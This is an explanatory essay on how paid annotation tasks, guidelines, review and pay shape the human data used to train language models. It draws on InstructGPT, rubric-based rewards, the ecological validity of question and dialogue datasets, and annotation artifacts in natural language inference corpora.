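# How annotation tasks and pay shape the human data that AI models are trained to imitate

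## How paid human writing becomes a training target

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn how to answer people partly from material that paid annotators produce. Annotators are people a company hires or recruits to write, label or judge data for training or testing a model. Some write the replies a chatbot should give. Others compare replies a model has produced, or list what a good reply must contain. Developers then train the model to match the results. A model's alignment target is whatever developers train it to match in order to make it behave as they want.

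Annotators write to instructions, for a fee, and usually for a reviewer to check, so it is unclear whether their writing shows how people communicate or how they behave under those conditions. This matters for AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, because one attractive idea in the field is that developers can align a model by having it imitate people. The model can imitate only the people in its data, and many of them were doing paid work when they wrote it.

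### From web text to rubrics

In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text, most of it from the internet, through a language model and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gets good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, because on a web page one question may follow another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still centers on the same basic method.

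The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which annotators write example responses, called demonstrations, and developers train the model to reproduce them. Each demonstration is therefore an imitation-based target, a piece of human behaviour for the model to copy. The procedure cannot separate the habits a company wanted from incidental ones, such as writing at a certain length, using a certain tone, or not asking a question.

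Next comes preference data. The model produces several responses to one prompt, and an annotator records which is better or gives each a rating. People can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, points out, and that makes judgements worth buying. Developers use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response *y* a single score *r(y)*. They fit the scores so that the gap between two responses predicts the annotator's choice:

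P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that the annotator is equally likely to pick either response, and a lead of 2 for A means that they pick A about 88% of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score well. This stage uses the annotator's choices rather than their prose, so anything that swayed those choices also affects the training. Lambert's list of such influences includes length, format, the annotator's culture and the interface on the screen.

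Since then developers have added rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring a response. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) likens writing them to designing the bar exam. The usual method, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), is to score the response on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add the results. For example, a rubric for a question about a sprained ankle might give 3 points for saying when to see a doctor, 2 for advising rest, and 1 for staying under 200 words. A short reply that says when to see a doctor but doesn't advise rest earns 4 out of 6, and that number becomes the reward.

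Rubrics spread because most work has no automatic test. In *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, the journalist Josh Dzieza (2026) explained that computers can check whether a program runs but have no comparable test for financial analysis or advertising copy. He reported that AI companies therefore pay professionals to write down what a good job looks like. Models can write rubrics too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), stronger models generated them from reference answers, which stood in for expert supervision. Criteria made for each prompt worked better than one fixed list of generic criteria.

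The rubric format also filters which judgments become training targets. The handbook for *ARISE-RL* (2026), whose rubric writers were six unpaid in-house colleagues, required each criterion to be a single, independently verifiable assertion with an explicit condition for passing. A reader's sense that a reply is patronising gets into such a list only if the reader can turn it into a yes-or-no test. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment that used 402 prompts, split between training and validation, to train a small model. Each prompt had about seven expert-curated yes/no criteria, and another model acted as the judge. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then slipped back. Scores improved most on style, phrasing and format criteria, while some criteria about content and fact stayed unmet. One short run on one small model cannot establish a general rule, but the result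 is consistent with the idea that the easily checked parts of good writing are also easily learned.

### One item, from assignment to training set

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an annotator is given the prompt "How do I tell my landlord I'm moving out early?" This already differs from everyday communication, because nobody present is moving out. A friend would ask how early and what the lease says, but the annotator has no one to ask. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They accept that an annotator's reading could differ from what the user meant.

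Annotators then read guidelines that set out the company's idea of a good answer. In InstructGPT's final evaluations, they were to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would prefer to get from a helpful "customer assistant". People in service roles like this talk differently from neighbours. Guidelines can also change while the annotators stay the same. During training, the researchers had annotators put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed the order for the final evaluations. They also told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or openness about what one does not know, and suspected that this was partly why the finished model hedged on simple questions.

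The annotator then writes the answer in an on-screen form, often with a target time, and in a product's voice. The answer depends on what they know about tenancy law and whether they feel free to leave the form to look something up. Some annotators have a chatbot write it, although data companies forbid this.

A reviewer reads the response and accepts it, returns it or rejects it. An annotator who wants more work then writes for both the imaginary tenant and the reviewer, and only the reviewer can reject the text. Review would alter the data even if annotators never changed their writing to please anyone, because rejected responses drop out. The losses can be large. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data, worth around $500,000, in which the buyer and vendor throw away much of the first batches while they settle what they want.

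Writers are paid for accepted work or for hours worked, and the scheme affects how much care is worth taking. Finally, the item goes into the training set as a prompt and a response. The text that the model learns to reproduce does not include its collection conditions, which are the instructions, interface, pay, time limit and review that produced it. Someone who later reads a clear paragraph about notice periods in the file cannot tell whether the writer had four minutes or forty to write it.

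### The people behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often these answers matched their own. Candidates also replied to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers set cut-offs of 75% agreement and a writing grade of 6 but applied them loosely.

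So the test partly picked people for agreeing with the researchers. The evidence mostly suggests that this didn't give the team peculiar tastes. A separate group, who weren't screened and supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened team. Members of the separate group agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team. But both groups came from the same vendors and were doing a paid task, so the comparison doesn't show what people would prefer outside a paid task.

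Nineteen annotators answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and roughly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans made up 17%.

The annotators wrote many of the questions as well as the answers. OpenAI needed instruction-like prompts to get started, and customers seldom sent such prompts to the ordinary GPT-3. Annotators therefore invented tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples attached, or made up prompts to fit the uses that customers had described when they applied for access. Of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning, 11,295 came from annotators and 1,430 from customers, so in almost nine cases out of ten the model learned from a paid answer to a paid question. These counts overstate how much annotators wrote, because the researchers built several training items out of one instruction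 by swapping the examples attached to it. Half of the demonstrations for annotators' prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, perhaps a dozen words. The median for customers' prompts was 39 tokens.

In the preference data, by contrast, four-fifths of the roughly 33,000 training prompts came from customers. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs to train on. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons.

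The recipe worked very well by OpenAI's chosen measure, annotator preference. Annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a set of annotators. They wrote that those preferences were influenced by, among other things, the instructions the annotators received, the people who gave them, and the fact that the annotators received them "as a paid job". They also asked for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data and, through it, the model.

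### How companies organise the work in 2026

The InstructGPT annotators were a small, full-time team who could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Much of the work now goes through intermediaries on a large scale. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's report in The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026).

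Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people along this supply chain. On one Mercor project, hundreds of contractors wrote prompts that someone might put to a chatbot, then the ideal response to each, then a detailed checklist defining that response. One such task took several hours and then went to other contractors for review. On other projects, Mercor splits up these jobs. Some people write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, others use them to score chatbot answers, and others turn a rubric into a "golden output", an ideal answer written to meet criteria that already exist.

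Contractors may also have to explain how they reached a golden output, writing in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The resulting "reasoning trace" becomes an example for the model to imitate. AI companies sometimes want material only for requests that their models get wrong, so contractors look for "stumpers", prompts that make a model fail. Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play a company and fill its shared drive with a hundred or more invented documents, which another team then uses to write stumpers. Most of these people do not know whose model they are training. Managers call the customer "the client", and confidentiality agreements bar contractors from naming it even if they find out.

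Some annotators work with real conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts and sometimes whole conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of responses. A summary of the user's earlier chats sometimes appears above the prompt. OpenAI withholds usernames and uses software to remove personal details, though it concedes that some get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

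The questions in Project Lily are about as natural as questions to a chatbot can be. Some users ask ChatGPT not to share the conversation, which suggests they did not expect a person to read it. But the company shapes how contractors judge the replies. One instruction guide calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so a contractor who marks a reply to someone else's question as natural is applying the company's standard.

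### Three things the question could mean

To doubt that paid text shows how people communicate is to make at least one of three complaints, and they need different evidence.

One complaint is that the text is unlike ordinary talk. An experienced lawyer may write a golden output that is accurate, careful and entirely her own work, yet unlike anything she would say to a client in person, where she would ask questions and watch the client's face. Testing this complaint means comparing annotators' responses with conversations that people had for their own reasons.

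The text may also be worse than the writer could produce. A lawyer on her ninth task of the evening, for example, may stop at an answer that will pass review. The right comparison is with what she would write under different pay, deadlines or instructions. Everyday conversation is not a useful comparison, because much of it is careless too.

The remaining complaint is that the writer copied the text or had a chatbot write it. Such text is nearly useless as evidence about people, even when it is excellent and sounds natural. Checking for it requires finding out where the text came from, because its quality doesn't show who wrote it.

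Lambert says it is still an open question whether judgements annotators make at work carry over to the people who use the product, and whether paid annotators differ from volunteers. Outsiders have had little chance to find out, because AI companies and their vendors rarely publish the instructions they give annotators. If a company doubled the time allowed for each task, it might well get better answers to questions about landlords, for example, but the annotator would still be writing without a tenant to talk to.

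## Whether paid responses resemble ordinary communication

Whether paid responses resemble ordinary communication is a question of ecological validity, a term from psychology for the degree to which findings or data carry over to naturally occurring situations. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) applied the term to the datasets behind voice assistants and similar systems. They suspected that researchers had collected more data by giving people tasks with no counterpart in ordinary life, and that progress on such data might never benefit real users.

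Ecological validity is separate from accuracy. An annotator can tell a tenant the correct notice period in a paragraph that nobody would send to a friend, while a friend's advice can be natural and sympathetic but wrong. Ecological validity is also separate from how well the annotators represent the population. A company could match its annotators to the public by age, country and education, but if it gave them all the same form and the same four-minute limit, they would all still be answering an imaginary tenant. Conversely, logs of real conversations can come from a narrow and unusual group of people.

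### Five departures from real use

de Vries and colleagues start from an ideal. Researchers find people who need help with some task and let them talk to what looks like a machine, while a hidden person, the "wizard", does the work. They train a model on the recorded exchanges, then have the same sort of people try it and say how satisfied they are. de Vries and colleagues list five common ways in which datasets fall short of this.

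Some datasets use synthetic language, which a program writes from templates or grammar rules. The results can be barely readable, such as a single question about whether a man's sibling married one person and influenced several others, most of them identified by their jobs on a film. Others use artificial tasks, in which real people use language for a purpose that exists only in the study. In one project, annotators wrote directions to send a robot to random spots in a house ("Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall"), though an owner would more likely ask a robot to fetch something.

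Researchers may also collect data from people who will never use the system. To build a dataset of database questions, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions for each of 200 databases. The students were not trying to learn the answers, and some of their questions read like database code translated into English, such as one about customers who "bought product 'food' at least once".

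A subtler problem is that scripts limit what participants can do and prime them to use the script's wording. In MultiWOZ, a large collection of dialogues about booking hotels and restaurants, each participant had a script to follow. One whose script called for Chinese food in the south of town asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". According to de Vries and colleagues, most people would probably just say "Chinese restaurant".

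Many datasets stop after a single turn. In a 1983 study, a customer asked a simulated sales assistant for the largest disk under $40,000 and followed up with "The largest under $50 000?", which makes no sense on its own. In a later study of people questioning a database, 36% of questions depended on what came before.

People write demonstrations, so the criticism about synthetic language doesn't apply unless an annotator had a chatbot write the response. The other criticisms on the list closely fit a demonstration in which an annotator invents a tenant's question and answers it once, following a company's guidelines. They fit less well when the prompt comes from a real customer, because somebody wanted the answer, but the annotator still can't talk to that customer.

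### Questions about pictures

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image, and its founders had blind users partly in mind. Yet the best-known dataset, *VQA* (2015), contains questions from sighted crowdworkers. The researchers told them about a smart robot that could recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, and instructed them, "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" The question also had to be easy for any human looking at the picture to answer, so crowdworkers had to look for questions whose answers they could already see.

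*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of questions that blind people asked because they wanted the answers. They used a phone app, released in 2011, to photograph something, record a spoken question and receive an answer, often from a crowdworker. The app collected 72,205 questions over four years. The researchers kept about 31,000 of them, after removing those whose askers had not agreed to share them and those that might reveal someone's identity or otherwise cause harm.

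The most common question in VizWiz was "What is this?", which a person trying to outwit a robot has little reason to ask. Some people opened with "Hi" or "Okay", and some recordings began late, leaving fragments like "Sell by or use by date of this carton of milk". Yes-or-no questions made up 4.8% of the total, whereas "yes" and "no" account for about 38% of all answers in *VQA*. The first figure counts questions and the second counts answers, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. For 28.6% of the VizWiz questions, at least half the crowdworkers who tried to answer judged that the photograph did not contain the answer. The picture was blurred, a finger covered the lens, or the expiry date was on the other side of the carton. The questions were similar in length to those in the older datasets, though, with a median of five words.

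Three leading models, trained on a later version of the VQA data, scored about 0.14 on the VizWiz questions, compared with 0.75 for people. Further training on VizWiz raised their scores to about 0.47. Much of the gain came from questions without an answer, on which accuracy rose from roughly 0.07 to 0.78. Accuracy on the largest group of ordinary questions rose only from about 0.15 to 0.29. The models had mostly learned to answer that a picture doesn't show what the asker wants, which they had little chance to learn from the crowdworkers' questions. Models trained or further trained on VizWiz also did poorly on the crowdworkers' questions, scoring between 0.22 and 0.32.

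Crowdwork does not explain all of this. The VizWiz askers were blind, spoke instead of typing, and took their own photographs, so many of their questions could not be answered because of the picture rather than how they were asked. The comparison does not include sighted people asking about their own photographs, who would presumably fall between the two groups.

### Questions about a text

The contrast between paid and ordinary writing is cleaner in datasets of written questions. For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers paid $9 an hour read a Wikipedia paragraph, spent about four minutes writing up to five questions on it, and highlighted each answer in the text. The researchers asked them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) instead started with queries that people had entered into Google,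 and annotators looked for the answer on a Wikipedia page.

A typical Google query in the collection is "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode". One SQuAD crowdworker asked "what other AAA Auto Club chose to simplify the divide?", which is hard to follow without the paragraph. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) puts the overlap between SQuAD questions and their passages at 53% of words. Crowdworkers evidently borrowed wording from the passages even though copy and paste was disabled. Some overlap is inevitable, since a question about oxygen has to mention oxygen, and the same analysis found 46% for a set of reading questions that call for more inference.

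The datasets differ even more in how many questions have answers. For 2.6% of the SQuAD test questions, at least one of the additional crowdworkers who tried them found no answer. In Natural Questions, annotators marked no answer for 51% of the queries. They rejected 14% for problems such as ambiguity or a false assumption, and found no usable answer on the page for the other 37%. These rates measure different things, because crowdworkers wrote each SQuAD question from a paragraph, whereas the Google researchers looked for a page after the question was asked. But Natural Questions resembles ordinary asking in this respect, since someone who wants to know something can't be sure where the answer is, or whether there is one.

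Natural Questions is still heavily filtered compared with a raw search log. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept only queries of eight words or more that several people had made within a short period, and only if the queries fitted certain grammatical patterns and a Wikipedia page ranked in the top five results. The length requirement excludes two-word searches, which are probably more ordinary.

How well a machine's search method works seems to depend on whether the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) compared two systems that had to find a relevant passage in all of Wikipedia before answering. One matched keywords, and the other had learned to match by meaning. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries, the learned method got 33.3% of answers right and the keyword method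 26.5%. On SQuAD, whose questions were written by people looking at the passage, the keyword method did better, by 33.2% to 20.2%. The learned method also did better on two more sets of real queries, while the keyword method did slightly better on a set of trivia questions, whose writers knew the answers. Lee and colleagues explain that people who know the answer put hints in the question, and that people who are looking at the passage reuse its words. The SQuAD result exaggerates the effect, however, because the gap was under two points on a separate batch of SQuAD questions. They trace the difference between the two SQuAD results to the dataset's reliance on only 536 articles.

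*TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) gives good reason to think that hired people can ask natural questions. The researchers showed annotators only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a question they actually wanted answered and that the snippet didn't answer. An annotator who saw "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then searched for an article that might contain the answer. For half of the English questions, the article they found didn't contain one. The English questions that did have an answer shared an average of 0.38 words with the text around it, compared with 1.52 in a dataset built from SQuAD.

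Task design therefore explains much of what looked like an effect of hiring writers. Crowdwork also doesn't skew questions in one consistent direction. Yes-or-no questions are common in VQA but make up less than 1% of SQuAD, where every answer had to be a span of text from the paragraph. They make up 10% of the English questions in TyDi QA. Even TyDi QA's questions are somewhat artificial, because Clark and colleagues discouraged questions about opinions, and people who are asked to be curious need an answer less than someone checking whether a pill is the right one.

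### Scripts, cars and politeness

Better task design also helps with dialogue. In *Crowdsourcing Ecologically-Valid Dialogue Data for German*, Frommherz and Zarcone (2021) had crowdworkers play the roles of a driver looking for a restaurant and the car's voice assistant. Drivers received a short story instead of a list of requirements. One story described holidays in Brittany with a girlfriend and a newfound love of baguettes and red wine, and added that Benno the dachshund should be able to come along. The driver had to work out that this meant a French restaurant that allows dogs, then ask for it in their own words.

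The researchers compared their 113 German dialogues with 113 restaurant dialogues from MultiWOZ. In MultiWOZ, 95% of the details that users mentioned, such as the cuisine or the time, were in the script, compared with 75% in the German set. MultiWOZ users reused 51% of the script's content words, while German users reused 15%. Users mentioned the details in exactly the script's order in 46 of the MultiWOZ dialogues and five of the German ones. When a MultiWOZ user changed a requirement, the alternative also always came from the script.

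These results show that looser instructions shape the data less. The study can't establish whether the German dialogues sound like real ones, because it includes no natural dialogue and both sets came from hired people playing parts, in different languages. The set-up also differed from ordinary conversation: each crowdworker read the dialogue so far, typed one turn and left the next to somebody else, so several strangers might have played a single "driver".

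Braunger, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Automatic Assessment of Crowdsourced Data for NLU*, came closer to a direct test. They gave 1,080 German crowdworkers written descriptions of seven things people do in a car, like setting the temperature to 23 degrees or calling Barack Obama, and had them record a voice command for each. For comparison they used 45 people in a driving simulator, who saw the same tasks as pictures and spoke to a system that seemed to obey. The variety of vocabulary was nearly the same in both groups. The manner was not:

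| Share of requests | Crowdworkers | Simulator drivers |
|---|---|---|
| With a politeness marker | 13.7% | 60.9% |
| Phrased as a command | 62% | 46% |
| Phrased as a statement ("I would like to…") | 5% | 27% |
| Without a verb | 11% | 5% |

Drivers speaking to a system that responded were far more courteous than people talking into a recorder. The politeness figures need some care because they include any request that opens in the first person, and the drivers made many more statements. The groups also differed in age, and an instructor sat in the passenger seat while the drivers spoke. Braunger and colleagues treat the drivers' speech as their standard of natural speech, but the drivers were volunteers in an experiment, carrying out tasks from a picture card.

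But when the researchers trained commercial and open-source language-understanding software on each set and tested it on requests from the simulator, the scores were very similar. This is the main evidence against giving ecological validity much weight, because it suggests that crowdworkers' stilted commands train a system as well as natural speech does.

This finding has two limits. First, the crowdworkers supplied thousands of training examples and the drivers fewer than 200, so quantity may have made up for lower quality, which would still be a good reason for a company to buy crowdwork. Second, the finding applies best to training that uses only the content of what people wrote, and least to training that imitates their wording. The software in this case had to recognise what the speaker wanted and pick out details such as the number 23. "Temperature 23" and "Could you please make it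 23 degrees?" call for the same output, so the differences in wording between the two groups hardly mattered. A language model in supervised fine-tuning has to reproduce the wording, so if its demonstrations are a quarter as polite as ordinary speech, it learns that lower level of politeness too.

### Logs of real chats

Since 2023 researchers have had large public logs of people talking to chatbots. Comparing annotators' prompts with these logs should show how natural the prompts are, but no one seems to have done a matched comparison. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), for example, compares real prompts with automatically generated ones, not with prompts that annotators made up. Its guidelines do warn that real requests can be "formal, detailed, and polished", so stiffness alone doesn't show that a prompt is artificial.

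The InstructGPT figures may be the nearest thing to a comparison. Annotators' answers to customers' prompts were typically about twice as long as their answers to invented ones, but the two sets of prompts asked for different things, which could explain some or all of the gap.

Chat logs contain requests that few annotators would probably invent for a reviewer to read. WildChat collects conversations from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share their logs. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) analyses WildChat's longer English prompts and reports that 10.8% of those classified ask for a story. Of these story prompts, 43.5% are sexually explicit, compared with 8.5% for WildChat as a whole.

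Offering free access in exchange for logs may also affect the data, by attracting particular people who want particular things. Another large log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a site where visitors compare models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M's conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. A visitor who makes up a riddle to see which model fails is doing something similar to what the VQA crowdworkers did, but unpaid. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) instead uses conversations that people published through the chatbots' own share buttons. This reduces the effect of knowing that researchers are watching, but it introduces another kind of selection because people choose which conversations to share.

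### What a natural answer would be

Nearly all of this evidence is about people asking questions. Demonstrations consist of answers, and it is much harder to say what those would look like in ordinary communication.

People always adapt to their listener, which is part of the difficulty. An annotator who writes more formally for a chatbot's user than for a sister is, in that sense, behaving naturally. De Vries and colleagues write that experimenters traditionally hide the wizard, the person playing the machine, because people talk differently to a machine than to a person. Researchers still disagree about why, according to Frommherz and Zarcone. Some think people see machines as a separate kind of thing and will always address them differently. Others think people apply ordinary social rules to computers, and that the differences will fade as the machines improve.

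Paid demonstrations also have no direct equivalent in ordinary communication, because before chatbots nobody had the role of answering strangers on every subject at any hour. Some existing roles are partly similar, but people in those roles would differ in how they answer someone who asks how to tell a landlord they are moving out early.

A reference librarian is perhaps the closest in role, being paid to help strangers with almost anything under an institution's rules. A good one would find out what the person needed before answering, and might refer them to a tenants' association instead of giving legal advice. The demonstration looks odd by comparison because it contains no questions. A forum answer is closer in format because it is written, has to stand by itself, and will be read by people other than the asker. But other members can add to it or contradict it, and those who don't know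 the answer can stay out of the thread, whereas the annotator has a form to fill in. A letter to a friend is the most natural of the three in the everyday sense, but it is the worst model to copy because its ease comes from shared history. A chatbot that wrote to a stranger as though it had always disliked their landlord would be pretending to have that history.

Whether a demonstration seems natural therefore depends on what it is compared with, and readers learn very little from the word "unnatural" if the writer doesn't name the comparison. It makes more sense to choose a comparison for each trait. Librarians are a fair standard for how much to ask a stranger before advising them, and forums are a fair standard for how long a written answer should be. Letters to friends are a poor standard for either.

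The concept survives this, I think, in a narrower form.

Even in the ideal procedure of de Vries and colleagues, the answers come from a person, the "wizard", who is pretending to be a machine. The "assistants" in the German study were also playing a role, with instructions that confined them to finding and booking restaurants. The ideal procedure's link to real life is the user, who has a need of their own and can object when the wizard misunderstands it. An annotator writing a demonstration plays the wizard with no user present. A company could supply a user by having annotators answer people with real problems, though the annotators would still be working for pay and under review.

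## Annotation artifacts left by task design

Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD questions with a passage in front of them and reused its words. This overlap is an annotation artifact, a regularity in the data that comes from how researchers set up the task rather than from what they meant it to capture.

An annotation artifact is a pattern that comes from the task's design, so collecting more data under the same instructions produces more of it, and new annotators who read those instructions tend to produce it too. Random errors, such as mislabeling a sentence after a lapse in attention, mostly cancel out in a large dataset. One annotator's personal habit, such as ending every answer with "Hope this helps!", disappears from new data if she leaves.

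Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding what one sentence implies about another. This is very different from answering a tenant's question, but every item has a label, so researchers can measure how well the annotator's wording alone predicts it.

### Two dogs in a field

An item in natural language inference has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). A model takes both sentences as input and predicts one of the three labels.

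*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. In the researchers' example, the original caption was "Two dogs are running through a field." A true caption could be "There are animals outdoors", a possible one "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and a false one "The pets are sitting on a couch".

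SNLI has 570,152 pairs. Four more crowdworkers labeled each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the corpus, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of the sample, so wrong labels are not SNLI's main problem. MultiNLI, a later corpus made in much the same way, takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024).

### Guessing from half the item

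In natural language inference, the correct label for a hypothesis should depend on its premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false of dogs in a field and true of dogs on a sofa. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with 34% or 35% for always guessing the most common label.

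The clues came from how crowdworkers wrote the three captions. To contradict a caption, they often used a negative word such as "nobody", "no" or "never". They also wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity, or mentioned a cat, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. To write an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", or replaced an exact number with "some" or "at least". To write a neutral sentence, they added something the caption did not specify, such as an adjective or a purpose. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the crowdworker added that she did so "to help provide for her family".

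Hypothesis length also correlated with the label in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Crowdworkers seem to have written some entailments by deleting words from the premise caption, since 8.8% of entailments contained only words from that caption, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels.

A made-up case shows how a single word leaks a label. Suppose that "not" occurs in 20% of contradictions and in 5% of each other class, and that the classes are equally common. Among 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, 30 contain "not", and 20 of those are contradictions:

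P(contradiction | "not") = 20 / (20 + 5 + 5) = 2/3

Seeing "not" in a hypothesis doubles the chance that it is a contradiction, from one third to two thirds. But a classifier with only this clue would hardly beat guessing. It would correctly label 20 of the 30 hypotheses with "not" and 95 of the 270 without it, or 38% of the 300. A classifier would need many clues to reach 67%. This fits what Gururangan and colleagues found in the real data, where even the most informative words were fairly rare and crowdworkers had used several strategies.

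The researchers divided each test set into "easy" items, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not. Three of the best models of the time, which all saw both sentences, scored 85% to 87% on the whole SNLI test set but 69% to 73% on the hard items. On MultiNLI, the best of them fell from 77% to 64%. Earlier scores had therefore overstated how well models could do inference. The split overstates the problem a little, because the wording of many hard items points to the wrong label, and a model that relies even slightly on wording will do worse on these than on items with no such clues. Scores around 70% are still twice what guessing would achieve.

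Deleting the easy items would not clean the data. If researchers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain in entailments and neutral sentences and become a clue to those labels. They would also lose good examples, because a sentence about a dog does entail that there is an animal. The problem is how words are distributed across the labels, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect.

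### Learning the annotator

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for traces of individual annotators in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, in which a few prolific annotators had written most of the items. Giving a model the identity of each item's writer raised its accuracy on all three datasets by 1.6 to 4.2 points, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been chance.

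Models could also identify an example's annotator from its text. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, a model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five annotators who wrote the most CommonsenseQA examples, and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. It scored below 0.5 on MultiNLI, which has 380 annotators and over 400,000 items.

Recognising annotators is a problem when models do worse on items from new ones, as happened on OpenBookQA. Geva and colleagues held out all the items by five minor annotators, trained on the rest, and repeated this with four other groups of five. Each time, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half the cases.

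To check whether some annotators simply write harder questions, the researchers took the busiest annotators one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's held-out items into the training data. Accuracy on the remaining items quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not have happened if the questions were just difficult. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed. Annotators' personal habits therefore seem to do the most damage in small datasets written by few people.

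### Copying the examples

Some of crowdworkers' writing habits seem to come from the task instructions. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the example about dogs in SNLI's instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and an added purpose, "to catch a stick", all of which were typical of the hypotheses people wrote.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, checked 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, for what they call instruction bias, in which crowdworkers repeat word patterns from the examples in their instructions. They read each dataset's examples, identified the most common pattern, and counted how often crowdworkers used it. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of the collected items. In MC-TACO, a dataset about time, all three examples of questions about duration contained "how long", as did 88% of the questions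 that crowdworkers wrote. In five datasets, the pattern was more frequent in the crowdworkers' writing than in the examples.

Some of these patterns are weak evidence. In several datasets the pattern is only "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", and many English questions start that way whatever the instructions contain. A small experiment by Parmar and colleagues is more convincing, because the only planned difference was whether the instructions included examples. Ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the instructions had examples and in 38% when they didn't. For a dataset whose examples favoured "What is the name", that phrase appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without.

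Copied patterns can narrow what a model learns. DROP is a dataset of questions that require arithmetic on a text, and most of them follow patterns such as "How many yards". A model trained only on these patterned questions scored 76 out of 100 on similar questions and 32 on the rest. Adding the minority of varied examples to the training data closed most of the gap. When trained on all of DROP, the model did slightly better on the rest than on the patterned questions. Across seven datasets, the gap after full training averaged about 4 points for smaller models and less for larger ones.

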